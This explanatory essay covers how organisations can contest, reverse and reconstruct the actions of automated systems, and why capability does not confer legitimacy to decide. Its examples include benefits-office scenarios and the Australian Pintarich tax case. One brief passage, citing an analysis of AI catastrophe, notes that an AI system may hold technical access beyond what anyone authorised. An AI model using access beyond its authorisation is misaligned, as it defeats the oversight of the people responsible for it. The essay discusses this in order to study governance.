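# Institutional sovereignty over automated systems: whether organisations can contest, undo and explain what their tools do

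## What it means for an organisation to control its automated systems

Institutional sovereignty over automated systems is an organisation's practical ability to contest, reverse and reconstruct what those systems do, and to change or stop them. An automated system is software that makes or carries out decisions wholly or partly without a person. Banks, tax offices, hospitals and employers have used such software for decades to calculate, sort and score. More recently, they have begun to let it act on the results by changing records, sending letters and moving money.

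### Rules, models and agents

Automated systems fall into three kinds. In a fixed-rule system, a person writes down every condition in advance, such as stopping a payment when reported income passes a threshold. Anyone who can read the rule can predict the result. A predictive model is fitted to data from past cases and produces an estimate for each new one, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Nobody writes the pattern it uses, but somebody still has to choose the score that triggers an action. An AI agent uses a language model to choose steps and carries them out with tools such as databases, email or payment services. The market-research firm IDC's *When AI Escapes the Sandbox* (2026) describes agents that execute code, work inside business applications and pursue objectives with limited human intervention. Many systems combine these kinds. For example, a model might score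 a case, a rule might set the cut-off, and an agent might carry out the resulting action.

A decision settles what should happen in a case, and acting on it then changes something in the world. A person would normally check the result between the two steps, even if the gap lasts only seconds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause catastrophe, separates responsibility for recommending an action from responsibility for executing it, because permission to act directly can change how fast and how far the consequences spread, and whether anyone can undo them, while removing a chance to review beforehand. Howarth (2026), in *Judgment Preservation in Augmented Intelligence Systems*, draws a similar distinction within organisations. Once software routes cases, reorders tasks or drafts messages for release, its accuracy is no longer the only concern.

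An organisation can lose control of its decisions even if it forbids its software to act. The business school IMD's *How to build an AI-ready sovereign enterprise* (2026) gives the example of a dashboard that monitors workforce mood and reports it to managers. The dashboard makes no decisions, but it selects which signals managers see and how much weight each one gets, so it shapes every decision they base on it.

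### Contestation, reversal and reconstruction

Contestation means challenging a decision through a process in which someone with the power to change it must respond. A complaints inbox that nobody has to answer does not count. The challenger may be the decision subject (the person or body the decision affects) or an employee who has noticed something odd.

Reversal means restoring the state that existed before an action. Where exact reversal is impossible, an organisation may still be able to use compensation, a further action that offsets the effects of the first. Reconstruction means establishing afterwards what a system did, on what inputs, under whose authority and why.

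An organisation can have any two of these capacities and lack the third. A housing association might, for example, rank applicants for flats by a scoring rule. It can reconstruct any ranking because it stores every input and every version of the rule, and it can reverse a ranking because a clerk can restore an applicant's place in the queue within a minute. But applicants cannot contest a ranking, because no member of staff has to answer their objections, so a wrong ranking stands until somebody happens to notice it.

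A retailer might use an agent to merge duplicate customer records. A manager must reply to complaints and may order corrections, and a log shows which records the agent merged and on whose instruction. If the agent merges two different customers who have the same name, the manager can order their histories separated, but nobody can do it because the retailer kept no copy of the old records.

*Owned AI* (Zinner, 2026), a briefing on what an organisation keeps when a supplier leaves, describes a scenario in which a team can no longer reconstruct its decisions. A contract ends on a Friday. On Monday the policy team still has all its finished documents but can no longer explain the reasons for their contents, because the sources, the rejected suggestions and the authority behind each approval were recorded in conversations on the supplier's system. The team could still withdraw a document, and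 a manager could still hear an objection to it but would have very little to judge the objection by. The capacities are separate, but a weakness in one makes the others less useful.

### Where the term comes from

"AI sovereignty" began as a term about states, which use it for their wish to depend less on a few foreign suppliers of chips, computing power and models. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, traces the term to earlier disputes over internet, data and digital sovereignty, none of which settled on a stable definition. The policies that go by the name therefore differ. Chile and Taiwan invest in home-grown open-source models for cultural autonomy, while France and Brazil build their capacity to regulate. Companies have since adopted the term to mean running AI on their own premises, avoiding dependence on vendors, and keeping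 hold of data and models.

The narrower phrase "institutional sovereignty" appeared in the trade press for IT managers in February 2026, for a layer missing from corporate AI governance. It covered authorship, accountability and continuity, and was meant to let leaders trace who authorised an action and who answers for the outcome. Tracing an authorisation is part of reconstruction, but correcting a wrong action requires more. In July, Collin Hogue-Spears argued in the magazine CIO that sovereignty in government was shifting in the same direction, away from training national models and towards public IT chiefs' control over data, vendors, audits and continuity.

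Palantir, a company that sells data and AI software to governments and large firms, has its own version. Palantir's *How Institutions Make Their Decision Systems Digital, Sovereign, and Compounding* defines sovereignty as an institution's practised ability to preserve and improve its decision-making while every technical component changes around it. The paper turns this into five questions:

- Can the institution replace a model without rebuilding the business context around it?
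- Can it reroute, fail over or roll back when a component changes?
- Can it preserve decision rights, permissions and its standard of quality?
- Can it keep operating while it evaluates or adapts the next model?
- Does it own the evidence it needs to improve?

These are good questions, but the vendor asking them proposes its own product as the answer to all of them. The Next Web's *Palantir’s ‘AI sovereignty’ manifesto is a war on how AI makes money* makes the same complaint about a separate nine-point statement by the company. It adds that European governments now use the sovereignty argument against Palantir itself. France's foreign intelligence service, for example, dropped it for a domestic rival. The five questions also leave out whether a person affected by a decision can object to it.

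*Decision Sovereignty* (Fritz, Fritz-Kalish and Bodrova, 2026) defines decision sovereignty as the capacity to execute, revise and sustain decisions to completion under uncertainty and stress. It focuses on organisations that stall after making a decision, and describes how contestation can grow faster than authority and bring projects to a halt. Under the definition used here, by contrast, an organisation that nobody can challenge has lost part of its sovereignty, however quickly it carries out its decisions.

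### Correction with authority, and options that survive

*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) is the most careful attempt to say what changing course requires. Tran reviews 72 works on digital sovereignty, innovation and the governance of technology, asks how institutions turn their data, computing power and expertise into an ability to revise what they have done, and offers two concepts.

Authoritative corrigibility requires that evidence of error reach a body with the power to order a correction and have it carried out. Tran's mechanism has four parts: a route for recording the evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned response that is itself open to review, and the practical power to implement that response. An advisory panel does not meet the condition if its findings never reach the people who control contracts or deployment. An organisation can consider the evidence,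 keep the system and still meet the condition, provided it documents its reasons and safeguards and can revisit the decision.

Retained option value is the worth of the alternatives that remain technically, contractually and organisationally feasible after an organisation has adopted a system. These include modifying the system, moving to another provider, returning to a simpler process, or ending the application while continuing the underlying service. Tran uses the concept qualitatively and does not put a price on it. A tested migration, a funded continuity plan and staff who still know the work are stronger evidence of these alternatives than a list of rival vendors or a termination clause, but they cost money even when nothing is going wrong.

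Two hypothetical hospitals in the review show that authority over a system and the practical ability to replace it can exist without each other. In the first, an oversight committee can order a system suspended, but the hospital has no safe way of working without it. The second could easily move to a different system, but no responsible body there has to consider a well-founded challenge to the current one, so the hospital has no route to making the switch.

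Both concepts operate on a larger scale than the three capacities. Suppose fifty people appeal against the same faulty rule and all win, but the rule stays in force. Contestation has worked in every case, but authoritative corrigibility is absent. A company that refunds all wrong charges but cannot replace the billing software that produces them has reversal without retained options.

Tran's review works mainly at the national level, comparing the United States, China and France within Europe. It also uses indicators from the OECD, the IMF and the World Bank, but Tran acknowledges that these largely fail to measure how correction and feasible exit work in practice. Tran kept no full record of the literature search, so nobody can check how the 72 works were chosen. Correction and feasible exit are therefore well-specified proposals, with little evidence yet about how often organisations meet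 them. Both can still be applied to a single organisation, because Tran ties each to a particular decision and allows the correcting authority to sit in management or procurement as well as in a regulator.

### Control on paper and control in practice

Formal control is what an organisation has on paper, such as a policy, a named owner or a right to approve. Practical control is the time, access, skill and authority to do something about a particular result. Social scientists described the difference long before AI. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) takes it from Max Weber, who separated the formal right to give a command from the probability that people will obey it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in decision support, draws on the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, for whom real authority belongs to whoever holds the information and takes the initiative.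 A system that drafts the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority even though managers still give formal approval.

*The Authority Resolution Framework* argues that agents shift the gap between formal authority and actual control to the people who configure them. Human staff have always bent or ignored instructions, so formal authority never quite matched what happened. An agent, on this view, has no ambitions of its own, which makes it a perfect instrument for whoever sets its objective, its permitted actions and the data it relies on. Few organisations watch these people closely. The argument holds only as far as the agent stays within its configuration, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a system may have technical access beyond what anyone authorised. It still identifies a real blind spot, because the manager who signs the policy and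 the engineer who sets the permissions are usually different people, and the engineer may work for the supplier.

An organisation can own its equipment without controlling it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers ownership, jurisdiction and access rights, from operational sovereignty, the ability to observe what the infrastructure is doing, make decisions about it and act on them. An operator that needs an outside provider to monitor its machines has only legal sovereignty. *The Responsibility–Control Gap in AI*, a study from the University of Gothenburg, finds that organisations reduce their external dependence when they bring data, infrastructure and models under their own control. Doing so does not address the internal causes of weak control, such as poor data governance, leaders who lack the relevant skills, and software that staff use without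 the IT department's approval.

Different writers list much the same requirements for practical control. Howarth asks for authority, competence, time, access to information and institutional backing. Arthur Sidney, in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026), requires that a responsible person or body receive relevant information, hold authority for the specific function, have the practical and technical means to intervene, and maintain all three as systems and vendors change. The consultancy Crowe says bluntly in *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner* that "a name in a box does not equal a control." Crowe argues that when a chatbot fails, the cause is usually a handoff between departments that everyone assumed somebody else owned.

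An organisation can have good procedures on paper and still get bad results. This happened to the British bank TSB, though in an IT migration rather than in automated decisions. According to CIO's *The increasing need to expand a tech knowledge base* (2026), the bank moved to a new platform in 2018 with a validated provider, testing and formal programme governance. Technical faults on the new platform then disrupted its branch, telephone, online and mobile services.

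It is harder to say how common the gap is. In a 2026 IBM study of 2,000 senior technology executives, reported by the software vendor BetterCloud, two-thirds said they answer for AI systems they do not fully control. BetterCloud also contrasts an IBM figure, that 87% of organisations claim to have clear AI governance frameworks, with an Economist Impact finding that 8% maintain a comprehensive one. These figures come from different research and use different standards ("clear" and "comprehensive"), so they cannot be compared precisely. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) proposes a more useful check that any organisation can run on itself, which is to ask whether, after a very expensive error, it could reconstruct what happened or only produce its ethics charter.

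Practical control is also distinct from legitimacy, which is the decision-maker's right to decide. According to an article in Times Higher Education, universities confuse the two when they respond to AI with value statements and ethics committees.

### Does "sovereignty" promise too much?

If sovereignty means supremacy and independence, no organisation has it, and the term cannot help distinguish a well-run organisation from a badly run one. A hospital or city council buys its cloud services, software and models from others. Yet some definitions do require independence. TechTarget, a technology publisher, defines sovereign AI in business as an organisation's ability to develop, deploy and govern AI independently of external infrastructure, hardware and models. Stanford HAI judges full self-sufficiency prohibitively costly for most countries, which puts it well beyond a city council. IMD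 notes that even the US Department of Defense could not simply override Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, when the company refused it unrestricted use.

Some definitions of sovereignty do not require self-sufficiency. Stanford HAI defines AI sovereignty as the capacity to choose one's dependencies and, if necessary, reconfigure them. IMD describes a sovereign enterprise as one that can "make, enact, and revise its own choices", whatever share of its technology it owns. By these definitions, an organisation may depend on suppliers for nearly everything and still be in control, as long as it can revise its choices.

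That reply is right, but it makes sovereignty easy to claim. Stanford HAI itself warns that the softer reading can produce a false sense of security, because vendors keep the leverage. Tran treats an alternative as feasible only relative to a specified decision, an acceptable level of service, the resources at hand and a time limit. Saying "we could always switch" therefore means little until someone specifies which system, how soon and with what harm to the people who rely on it. Sovereignty is then a matter of degree and can differ from one system to the next. The word still fits badly in one respect, because a traditional sovereign answers to nobody, while an organisation that takes contestation seriously has to answer to the people its systems affect.

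### An invented benefits office

Suppose a city benefits office handles 20,000 cases a month. A predictive model flags 1,200 of them as overpaid, and 10% of those flags are wrong. For each flagged case, an AI agent sends the claimant a letter and withholds money from the next payment.

Each month the office correctly identifies 1,080 overpayments and wrongly treats 120 claimants as owing money, which adds up to 1,440 wrong flags a year if nothing changes. The 10% is the share of flags that are wrong, so it doesn't measure how many overpayments the model misses among the other 18,800 cases. The office also doesn't know which 120 of the 1,200 flags are wrong, because the model flags every case in the same way.

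The flag is a judgement about a case, while the letter and the deduction are actions, and in this office no person intervenes between the flag and those actions. The office has an AI policy, and the head of benefits is the named owner of the system, but practical control depends on what people can do when a flag is wrong. It depends on whether the claimant can reach an official who must answer and can release the money, and whether the office can restore what the agent withheld. It also depends on whether anyone can establish which records produced the flag and who allowed the agent to make deductions without asking. If the head of benefits learns that one flag in ten is wrong, control depends on whether the supplier would have to adjust the model, and whether the office could switch the agent off on a Monday and still pay everyone that week.

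## Why a capable system is not thereby entitled to decide

If the supplier of the benefits office's model improved it until every flag was correct, the office would no longer wrongly treat 120 claimants a month as owing money. But a software agent would still withhold payments from everyone the model flagged. Any of those people could accept that they owed the money and still ask who had allowed the agent to take it, because the model's accuracy does not establish that anyone did.

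Capability is how well a system performs a task. Engineers can measure it by running the system on past cases with known answers. Legitimacy, the right to decide, depends on how the decision-maker came to hold that power, so such tests cannot measure it.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that capability does not authorise has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Deciding for other people is a form of power over them.
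2. Among equals, anyone who holds such power needs a reason why they, rather than someone else, hold it.
3. Accuracy shows that decisions are good, but it does not show who may take them.
4. Capability alone therefore entitles nobody to decide.

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) make this case in detail in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*. They define power as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests. By that definition, a bank that scores loan applicants holds power over them, and so does the supplier who chose what the score should predict. Several parties can therefore hold power through one system, and each needs to be entitled to it.

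To ask whether a system is legitimate is to ask whether the people who build it, buy it and switch it on may use it to decide for others. Stone and Mittelstadt's definition covers those people. One objection is that software is the wrong kind of thing to judge for legitimacy. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a paper on government by algorithm, argues that opaque rule is illegitimate because it leads to violations of duties that rulers owe the public. Algorithms do not seem to bear those duties, so standards designed for human rulers apply to them with less force. This is persuasive about the software itself, since a scoring model owes nobody an explanation, but not about the people who build and use it.

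The power to jail or tax people obviously needs a justification, but demanding one for small powers seems excessive. A girl may choose the family's dinner on her birthday whatever her brother prefers, and custom is reason enough. Stone and Mittelstadt allow for such cases by holding that the appropriate justification depends on the type of power and the burden of providing it. A shop that sorts its products by predicted interest needs very little justification, while a court that uses a risk score to detain people before trial needs a great deal.

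The argument depends mostly on the premise about accuracy. Stone and Mittelstadt defend it with three questions that the philosopher Seth Lazar asks about any power: who holds it, how they exercise it, and what they use it for. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern how someone exercises power, so they don't explain why Magistrate Smith may set a defendant's bail and a passer-by called Joe may not. Stone and Mittelstadt's main example is a friend who spends impulsively and likes risky investments. You may have an excellent record as an investor, care about your friend and be certain to make better choices, but you still have no right to manage your friend's money.

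Some philosophers reject the separation and hold that a power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends in a way that no feasible alternative could improve on. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that people can still have a moral complaint against a power that produces good results. The apartheid government of South Africa was justified in using force to enforce its law against murder, but this did not give it a right to rule.

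A decision-maker can lose its entitlement to decide by using its power badly, even though it cannot gain that entitlement by performing well. For example, if a legislature empowers an agency on condition that it acts fairly, an unfair decision falls outside the agency's powers.

### Acceptance and entitlement

People may accept a decision-maker who has no right to decide, or reject one who does. Social scientists often follow Max Weber and count an institution as legitimate to the extent that the public believes it is. Stone and Mittelstadt call this descriptive legitimacy, called perceived legitimacy here. They distinguish it from normative legitimacy, which requires that an institution's power meet the conditions that would justify it. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had perceived legitimacy until their misconduct became public.

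Stone and Mittelstadt expect the public to misjudge an organisation's right to decide especially often when it uses automated systems, because people stop questioning institutions they deal with every day, numerical outputs look objective, and suppliers keep their methods secret. Public belief cannot settle whether an organisation has the right it claims, but it is still worth studying because it puts pressure on organisations that depend on it, as campaigns against sweatshop labour did with Nike and Apple.

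In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) focuses on whether the public recognises a system's authority. Abiri argues that performing well does not give a system the right to decide, citing social media as evidence. Platforms gave far more people the means to publish and organise, yet the public came to question why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. A system can work well and still provoke resistance that makes it ungovernable.

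Abiri proposes three principles for regulators. Integration means making the rules for AI in institutions that a community already treats as authoritative, such as legislatures, agencies or recognised professional bodies. Familiarity means publishing rules and reasons in forms that people know how to read, with stable categories and a log of changes, so that they can predict how a system will treat them. Contestation requires an impartial reviewer and a remedy if a decision was wrong.

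Abiri also distinguishes "thin" legality, which requires public, stable and consistently applied rules, from "thick" legality, which also requires that the community wrote the rules, can follow the reasons for them and can challenge them. Abiri cites research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legality without rights guarantees or independent courts still raised perceived legitimacy, even for online censorship. Signs of fair treatment, such as being heard and respected, had a larger effect.

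That finding supports Stone and Mittelstadt's warning. If orderly procedures can make censorship more acceptable, an organisation can win acceptance for its software with a rulebook and a review board without changing the basis of its power. Abiri calls this danger legitimacy-washing. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts, can improve how Meta moderates speech but cannot justify Meta's power over that speech.

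Integration comes closest to supplying an entitlement to decide, because it moves the choice of rules to a body already entitled to make it. Familiarity, by contrast, gives people a clear and stable rulebook, which helps them live under a system no matter who wrote the rules.

### Where an entitlement might come from

If capability cannot supply an entitlement, something else must. Stone and Mittelstadt examine three candidates that political philosophers developed for the state.

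Consent makes someone else's power an extension of a person's own choice, but only if it is informed and voluntary. Many people don't know that a system is judging them, and technical explanations may not help those who do. A more serious problem is that people often have no alternative. A defendant cannot choose a court that doesn't use risk scores, and a parent may find the only school without algorithmic admissions too far away. People with little money have the fewest alternatives, so a rule based on consent would leave them the most exposed to illegitimate systems. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimise low-stakes uses, where people can reasonably go without the service.

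Public reason, an idea associated with John Rawls, requires those in power to justify the basic terms of society by reasons that no reasonable person would reject, such as equal political rights and the rule of law. The philosopher Reuben Binns has proposed extending it to disputes over algorithmic decisions. But shared principles are too general to settle the details. A tool that predicts reoffending will wrongly label some people dangerous and wrongly clear others. With a given model, moving the cut-off to reduce one error increases the other. The equality of citizens doesn't determine where the cut-off should be, and reasonable people disagree about how to weigh the harms of prison against public safety. Public reason works better where a system has become part of the basic structure of society, or where the people affected share many beliefs, as members of a profession might.

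Democratic authorisation starts from the idea that power is a problem because it is unequally distributed. If everyone has equal influence over the rules, nobody is simply subject to another person's will. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about this approach and answer three objections to it.

Millions of people cannot vote on every system, but they can elect representatives, bind them to a programme and contest their actions. The public lacks technical knowledge, but it does not need to make technical decisions. Parliament, for example, decides who may sell insurance, how much capital they must hold and which kinds of discrimination are illegal, and insurers set premiums within those limits. Real democracies fall well short of equal influence, because money and education give some citizens more. Stone and Mittelstadt accept this and treat legitimacy as a matter of degree.

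Stone and Mittelstadt do not say how much equality is enough, so their account is more useful for tracing where a power came from than for grading it. An organisation can ask which statute, contract or vote gave it the power it now exercises through software, and whether the grant covered this use. If nobody can find such a source, they suggest that the right response in many cases is to abolish the system rather than create one.

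### Should the better judge decide?

The most serious challenge to the argument comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", is that authority is justified by what it does for the people under it. An authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. It must also be more important to act correctly on the matter than to decide for oneself.

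If Raz is right, capability can be a source of authority. Suppose a hospital's dosing software catches dangerous combinations of drugs more reliably than any doctor on the ward. The doctors already have reason to avoid poisoning their patients, and they will avoid it more often if they follow the software. On Raz's account, that kind of fact justifies authority. The example of the impulsive friend does not refute Raz, who can say that when people run their own finances, deciding for themselves counts for more than getting the best return.

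The political philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better does not by itself give someone the right to rule. In an online debate, Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund compares the inference to reasoning, "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule." Some further principle has to connect the two claims. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) gives the example of a doctor, whose right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent rather than from medical skill. In politics most people never consented, so rulers need some other justification. Estlund argues that this justification must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, a category that excludes the crazy and the vicious but includes many people who are merely mistaken. Since such people can reasonably doubt who the experts are, expertise cannot justify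 ruling them.

The economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund's opponent in the debate, replies in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason for being in charge than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that the acceptability test is close to a circular defence of democracy. This second objection has some force, because the test's result depends on which views count as qualified, and Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise* (2016), notes that critics doubt anyone can draw that line in a principled way.

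Viehoff argues that following an expert helps people only if they can identify the expert more reliably than they could judge the matter themselves. Viehoff thinks that citizens of a diverse society rarely meet this condition in politics, so no expert acquires general authority over them.

Raz's test can favour following the same automated system for one person and not for another. A ward doctor can compare the dosing software's record with the hospital's own errors, but a benefits claimant usually cannot inspect the model's record and may know things about the case that are missing from the model's data. For example, a claimant whose employer reported the same wages twice is the better judge of that month's income, however good the model is on average.

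Raz's theory also concerns whether people have a duty to follow directives, but the benefits agent withholds claimants' money rather than directing them to do anything. Even if the theory shows that a caseworker has good reason to follow the model's advice, it does not by itself show that the office has a right to make the deduction.

Capability still matters after these objections. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses a reply to Estlund by the philosopher Jason Brennan, who argues that incompetence can be a reason to deny people power even if competence is not enough to give it to them. Viehoff distinguishes the claim that people must obey experts from the claim that experts should hold offices whose authority is justified on other grounds. Viehoff doubts that experts have a right to such offices but sees nothing wrong in considering expertise when filling them. An organisation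 that already has the right to make a decision may likewise choose its tools by how well they work, and it has a strong reason to reject one that works badly.

### Automating a power that someone already holds

Most organisations say that their software gives them a faster way to use power they already had, not that they have power because the software is clever. *Against "Democratizing AI"* (Himmelreich, 2022) opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. According to Stone and Mittelstadt, one of the arguments is that AI creates no new need for legitimation, because organisations use it inside systems that are already coercive or because it does not make coercion more pervasive. On this argument, a tax office that could always demand payment needs no new mandate to demand it by computer.

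Stone and Mittelstadt accept part of this. They assume that already legitimate powers need no second justification, and they support Himmelreich's suggestion to govern AI through existing legislatures and regulators. Their disagreement is about when a power remains the same. They say that if a new party joins, or the kind of power over the decision subject changes, a new relation exists and needs its own justification, even if the total amount of coercion stays the same.

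COMPAS is a risk-assessment tool that American courts have used when deciding whether to detain people before trial. It gave its developer, Northpointe, influence over a decision that had belonged to the state. It also changed how judges decide, because they could now rely on a score whose workings were hard to see.

The reply is sound for COMPAS, but without some limit it would also apply to a court that buys a new calculator, since that too brings a new supplier into the court's work. Stone and Mittelstadt are even uneasy about the British government's trial of a ChatGPT-based assistant for its website, because they think it gave OpenAI control over how the public deals with government services. A chatbot that answers questions can mislead people, but it does not grant or refuse them anything. A workable limit is to apply the reply only where the supplier or the software now settles something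 that the law left to the authorised party. That covers a supplier who chooses the score at which a defendant counts as dangerous, but not one who sells the court a calculator.

The limit matters for private employers. The law lets a company choose whom to hire, subject to rules against discrimination, and Stone and Mittelstadt include screening job applicants among the powers that may need no further legitimation. A company that writes down its own requirements and has software check applications against them is using a power it already had.

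A company might buy a score for job applicants' "predicted success" from a supplier that will not reveal what goes into it. The company still signs the rejection letters, but the supplier has decided what success means. Applicants also have less freedom to look elsewhere if every large employer in the area buys the same score. An employer can regain most of its control over the decision without new legislation by choosing the criteria itself and requiring the supplier to apply them.

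### Accurate without permission, authorised but often wrong

Capability and legitimacy can fail separately, and the failures need different remedies. Suppose an engineer at the benefits office gives an agent permission to close duplicate claims. Over six months it closes 400, every one of them a true duplicate, but nobody responsible for claims agreed to this. The claimants have lost nothing they were owed, so reopening the claims would be pointless. However, the engineer had no right to delegate that power, and nobody has decided what the agent may close next. More testing would not fix this. The head of benefits, if entitled to do so, must either approve the arrangement and set its limits or stop it.

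The reverse case is a system that a competent body approved but that often errs. Estlund's account of juries explains why some errors are tolerable. A jury's verdict binds people even if it is mistaken, so a jailer may not free a prisoner just because the jailer thinks the jury got it wrong. The verdict would not bind them if juries decided at random, because a jury's authority depends partly on a procedure that tends to find the truth, through evidence, cross-examination and deliberation. Estlund does not require the procedure to be the most accurate available.

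By that standard, a model whose flags are right nine times out of ten is far better than choosing names at random. But that accuracy alone does not entitle the office to act on each flag as a court acts on a verdict. A jury hears the defence before it convicts, while the benefits agent takes the money before anyone has heard from the claimant. If the city council also authorised the system on condition that no more than 2% of its flags were wrong, the office has been acting outside its authority at 10%, even if a philosopher would accept that error rate.

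### A letter that nobody decided to send

An Australian tax dispute depended on whether a computer-generated letter counted as a decision. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The request went to an officer, Ian Celantano, who believed he needed a senior colleague's approval to cancel more than A$75,000, although the law allowed him to cancel all the interest.

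After phone calls that left the two men with different understandings, Celantano keyed some data into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter, dated 8 December, said the tax office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, including interest, by 30 January 2015. Celantano did not read it before it went out. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money from a bank and paid on time. In May 2016 the tax office decided to cancel only part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and could not use it again.

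In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges read the letter as Pintarich had, as an offer to settle the whole account, but two of them ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Celantano had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so the letter expressed a decision nobody had made. They accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such a situation unlikely to arise often.

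Justice Kerr dissented. An officer who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it unchecked has still made a decision, and Kerr saw no difference here. The tax office also treated the payment arrangement in the letter as a real decision while disowning what the same letter conveyed about interest. Kerr doubted that the problem was rare, since government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, supports this doubt with a 2017 count of 29 legislative provisions, across 11 federal agencies, that expressly let computers decide.

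The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. A Tax Institute commentary (2018) found the debate over what counts as a decision intellectually engaging but useless for running a modern tax system. Sacher and Santow (2025), in *Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government*, read the judgment as implying that the more an agency automates, the less a court can review, which could reward agencies for removing people from the process. They propose amending the law so that automation never counts against treating an action as a decision.

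The ruling is narrower than that reading. It concerned a letter that misreported a human officer's thinking, under a statute that requires the tax commissioner to be satisfied of certain things before cancelling interest. The majority accepted that their general description of a decision might not fit every issue, and the case involved no statute that let a computer decide. Pintarich also argued that the letter had created a contract and that the tax office should be held to what it had told him, but he raised these arguments too late for the court to consider. The case leaves open whether fully automated decisions can escape review.

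The majority's view is partly right, because a template has no authority to cancel a tax debt, even if the letter it produces looks official. But the tax office chose to use the template and to send letters unread, and the taxpayer bore the cost of the mistake. If an organisation may say that its software had no power to decide, people who relied in good faith on the software's output need some protection.

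### What a machine may decide

A legislature can settle in advance who is responsible for decisions made by software. Australia's Business Names Registration Act, which Kerr cited, allows computer programs to make decisions that count as the agency's own. Sacher and Santow want the government to explain why such a provision is appropriate before putting it to Parliament. The provision should then identify the decisions it covers, the people who remain responsible for them, and the safeguards.

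Except in exceptional circumstances, they would also keep software away from discretion, meaning a choice that the law leaves to an official's judgement. In Pintarich's case, the discretion was over whether to cancel the interest on a debt. Anyone can check the arithmetic used to calculate interest, but the statute allows it to be cancelled where special circumstances make this "fair and reasonable", or where it is "otherwise appropriate". Software can apply those words only if somebody has chosen in advance what will count as fair. Parliament gave that choice to the tax commissioner, and automation could pass it to a programmer without anyone noticing.

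Human discretion also has faults. Two officials may treat identical cases differently, and software that applies a published rule can keep an agency closer to what the legislature intended than thousands of employees with their own habits can. That is a good argument for replacing some discretion with rules, but the body entitled to make those rules should make them openly before anyone automates them. Even then, the rules will miss some circumstances that nobody foresaw, and discretion exists partly to deal with those.

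A benefits office may let an agent calculate overpayments and draft letters, because its staff can check both against rules the office is entitled to apply. Before the agent withholds any money, someone must establish that the law allows the office to make the deduction without a prior hearing and that whoever assigned the task to the agent had the power to do so. The office must also choose the model's cut-off itself. An engineer can give the agent access to the payment system but not the authority to withhold money, because the engineer never had that authority.

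## Contesting a decision: who can object and who must answer

An office with the authority to withhold benefits can still withhold them from the wrong person. Contestation gives that person a way to get the mistake corrected, because someone with the power to change the decision must answer the challenge. Complaints, satisfaction surveys and explanations can look similar, but they don't require this. If a claimant rings to say that money is missing, staff can log the complaint, apologise and leave the deduction in place. The office can ignore feedback from a survey. It can also explain clearly why the model flagged a case and still stand by a wrong decision.

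One difference between a survey and an appeal is what happens if the organisation ignores the response. An office has no duty to anyone to read its survey responses, but if it ignores an appeal it breaches a duty, and the claimant can take the matter elsewhere, for example to a tribunal.

### Objectors inside and outside

People affected by a decision know the facts of their own cases. A claimant can see that an employer has reported the same wages twice, but rarely knows whether this has happened to anyone else. A caseworker who takes forty calls about similar letters may notice the pattern, but has to worry about how a manager will react to an objection. Auditors can open any file and don't answer to the manager who runs the system, but they usually investigate only when asked, and only the question they were given.

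Sacher and Santow want government agencies to support staff who report system errors or patterns of complaints to senior officials, to let them report anonymously, and to keep data on these reports for outside overseers. These measures would get the evidence to the right officials, but the reports would count as contestation only if those officials also had a duty to reply.

### What an effective challenge needs

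A challenge can correct an automated decision, and keep it from recurring, only if six things are in place:

1. **Notice.** The person has to learn that there was a decision, that software made or shaped it, and how to object. A job applicant who never hears back from a screening system has nothing to appeal against.
2. **Reasons.** These must be specific enough to reveal a mistake. "Our records show a discrepancy" will not lead a claimant to the wages that an employer reported twice.
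3. **Standing**, the right to bring a challenge. If only the claimant may object, a carer or an advice charity that spots the error can do nothing about it.
4. **A reviewer with authority and independence.** A call-centre worker may agree with the claimant but be unable to change the result. A manager with a recovery target can change it but has a reason not to.
5. **A remedy.** The office must release the money, and soon enough for the claimant to pay the rent.
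6. **A correction to the rule.** Otherwise the system will make the same mistake about somebody else next month.

Failures early in the chain are hard to see from inside the organisation. People who never received notice do not appear in the appeal figures, so a low number of appeals can mean that the system works well or that nobody knows how to object. A failure to correct the rule is also easy to overlook, because every appeal file shows a satisfied claimant. An appeals desk that corrects individual decisions but not the rule may even make the organisation seem more legitimate.

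### The right to contest in European and British law

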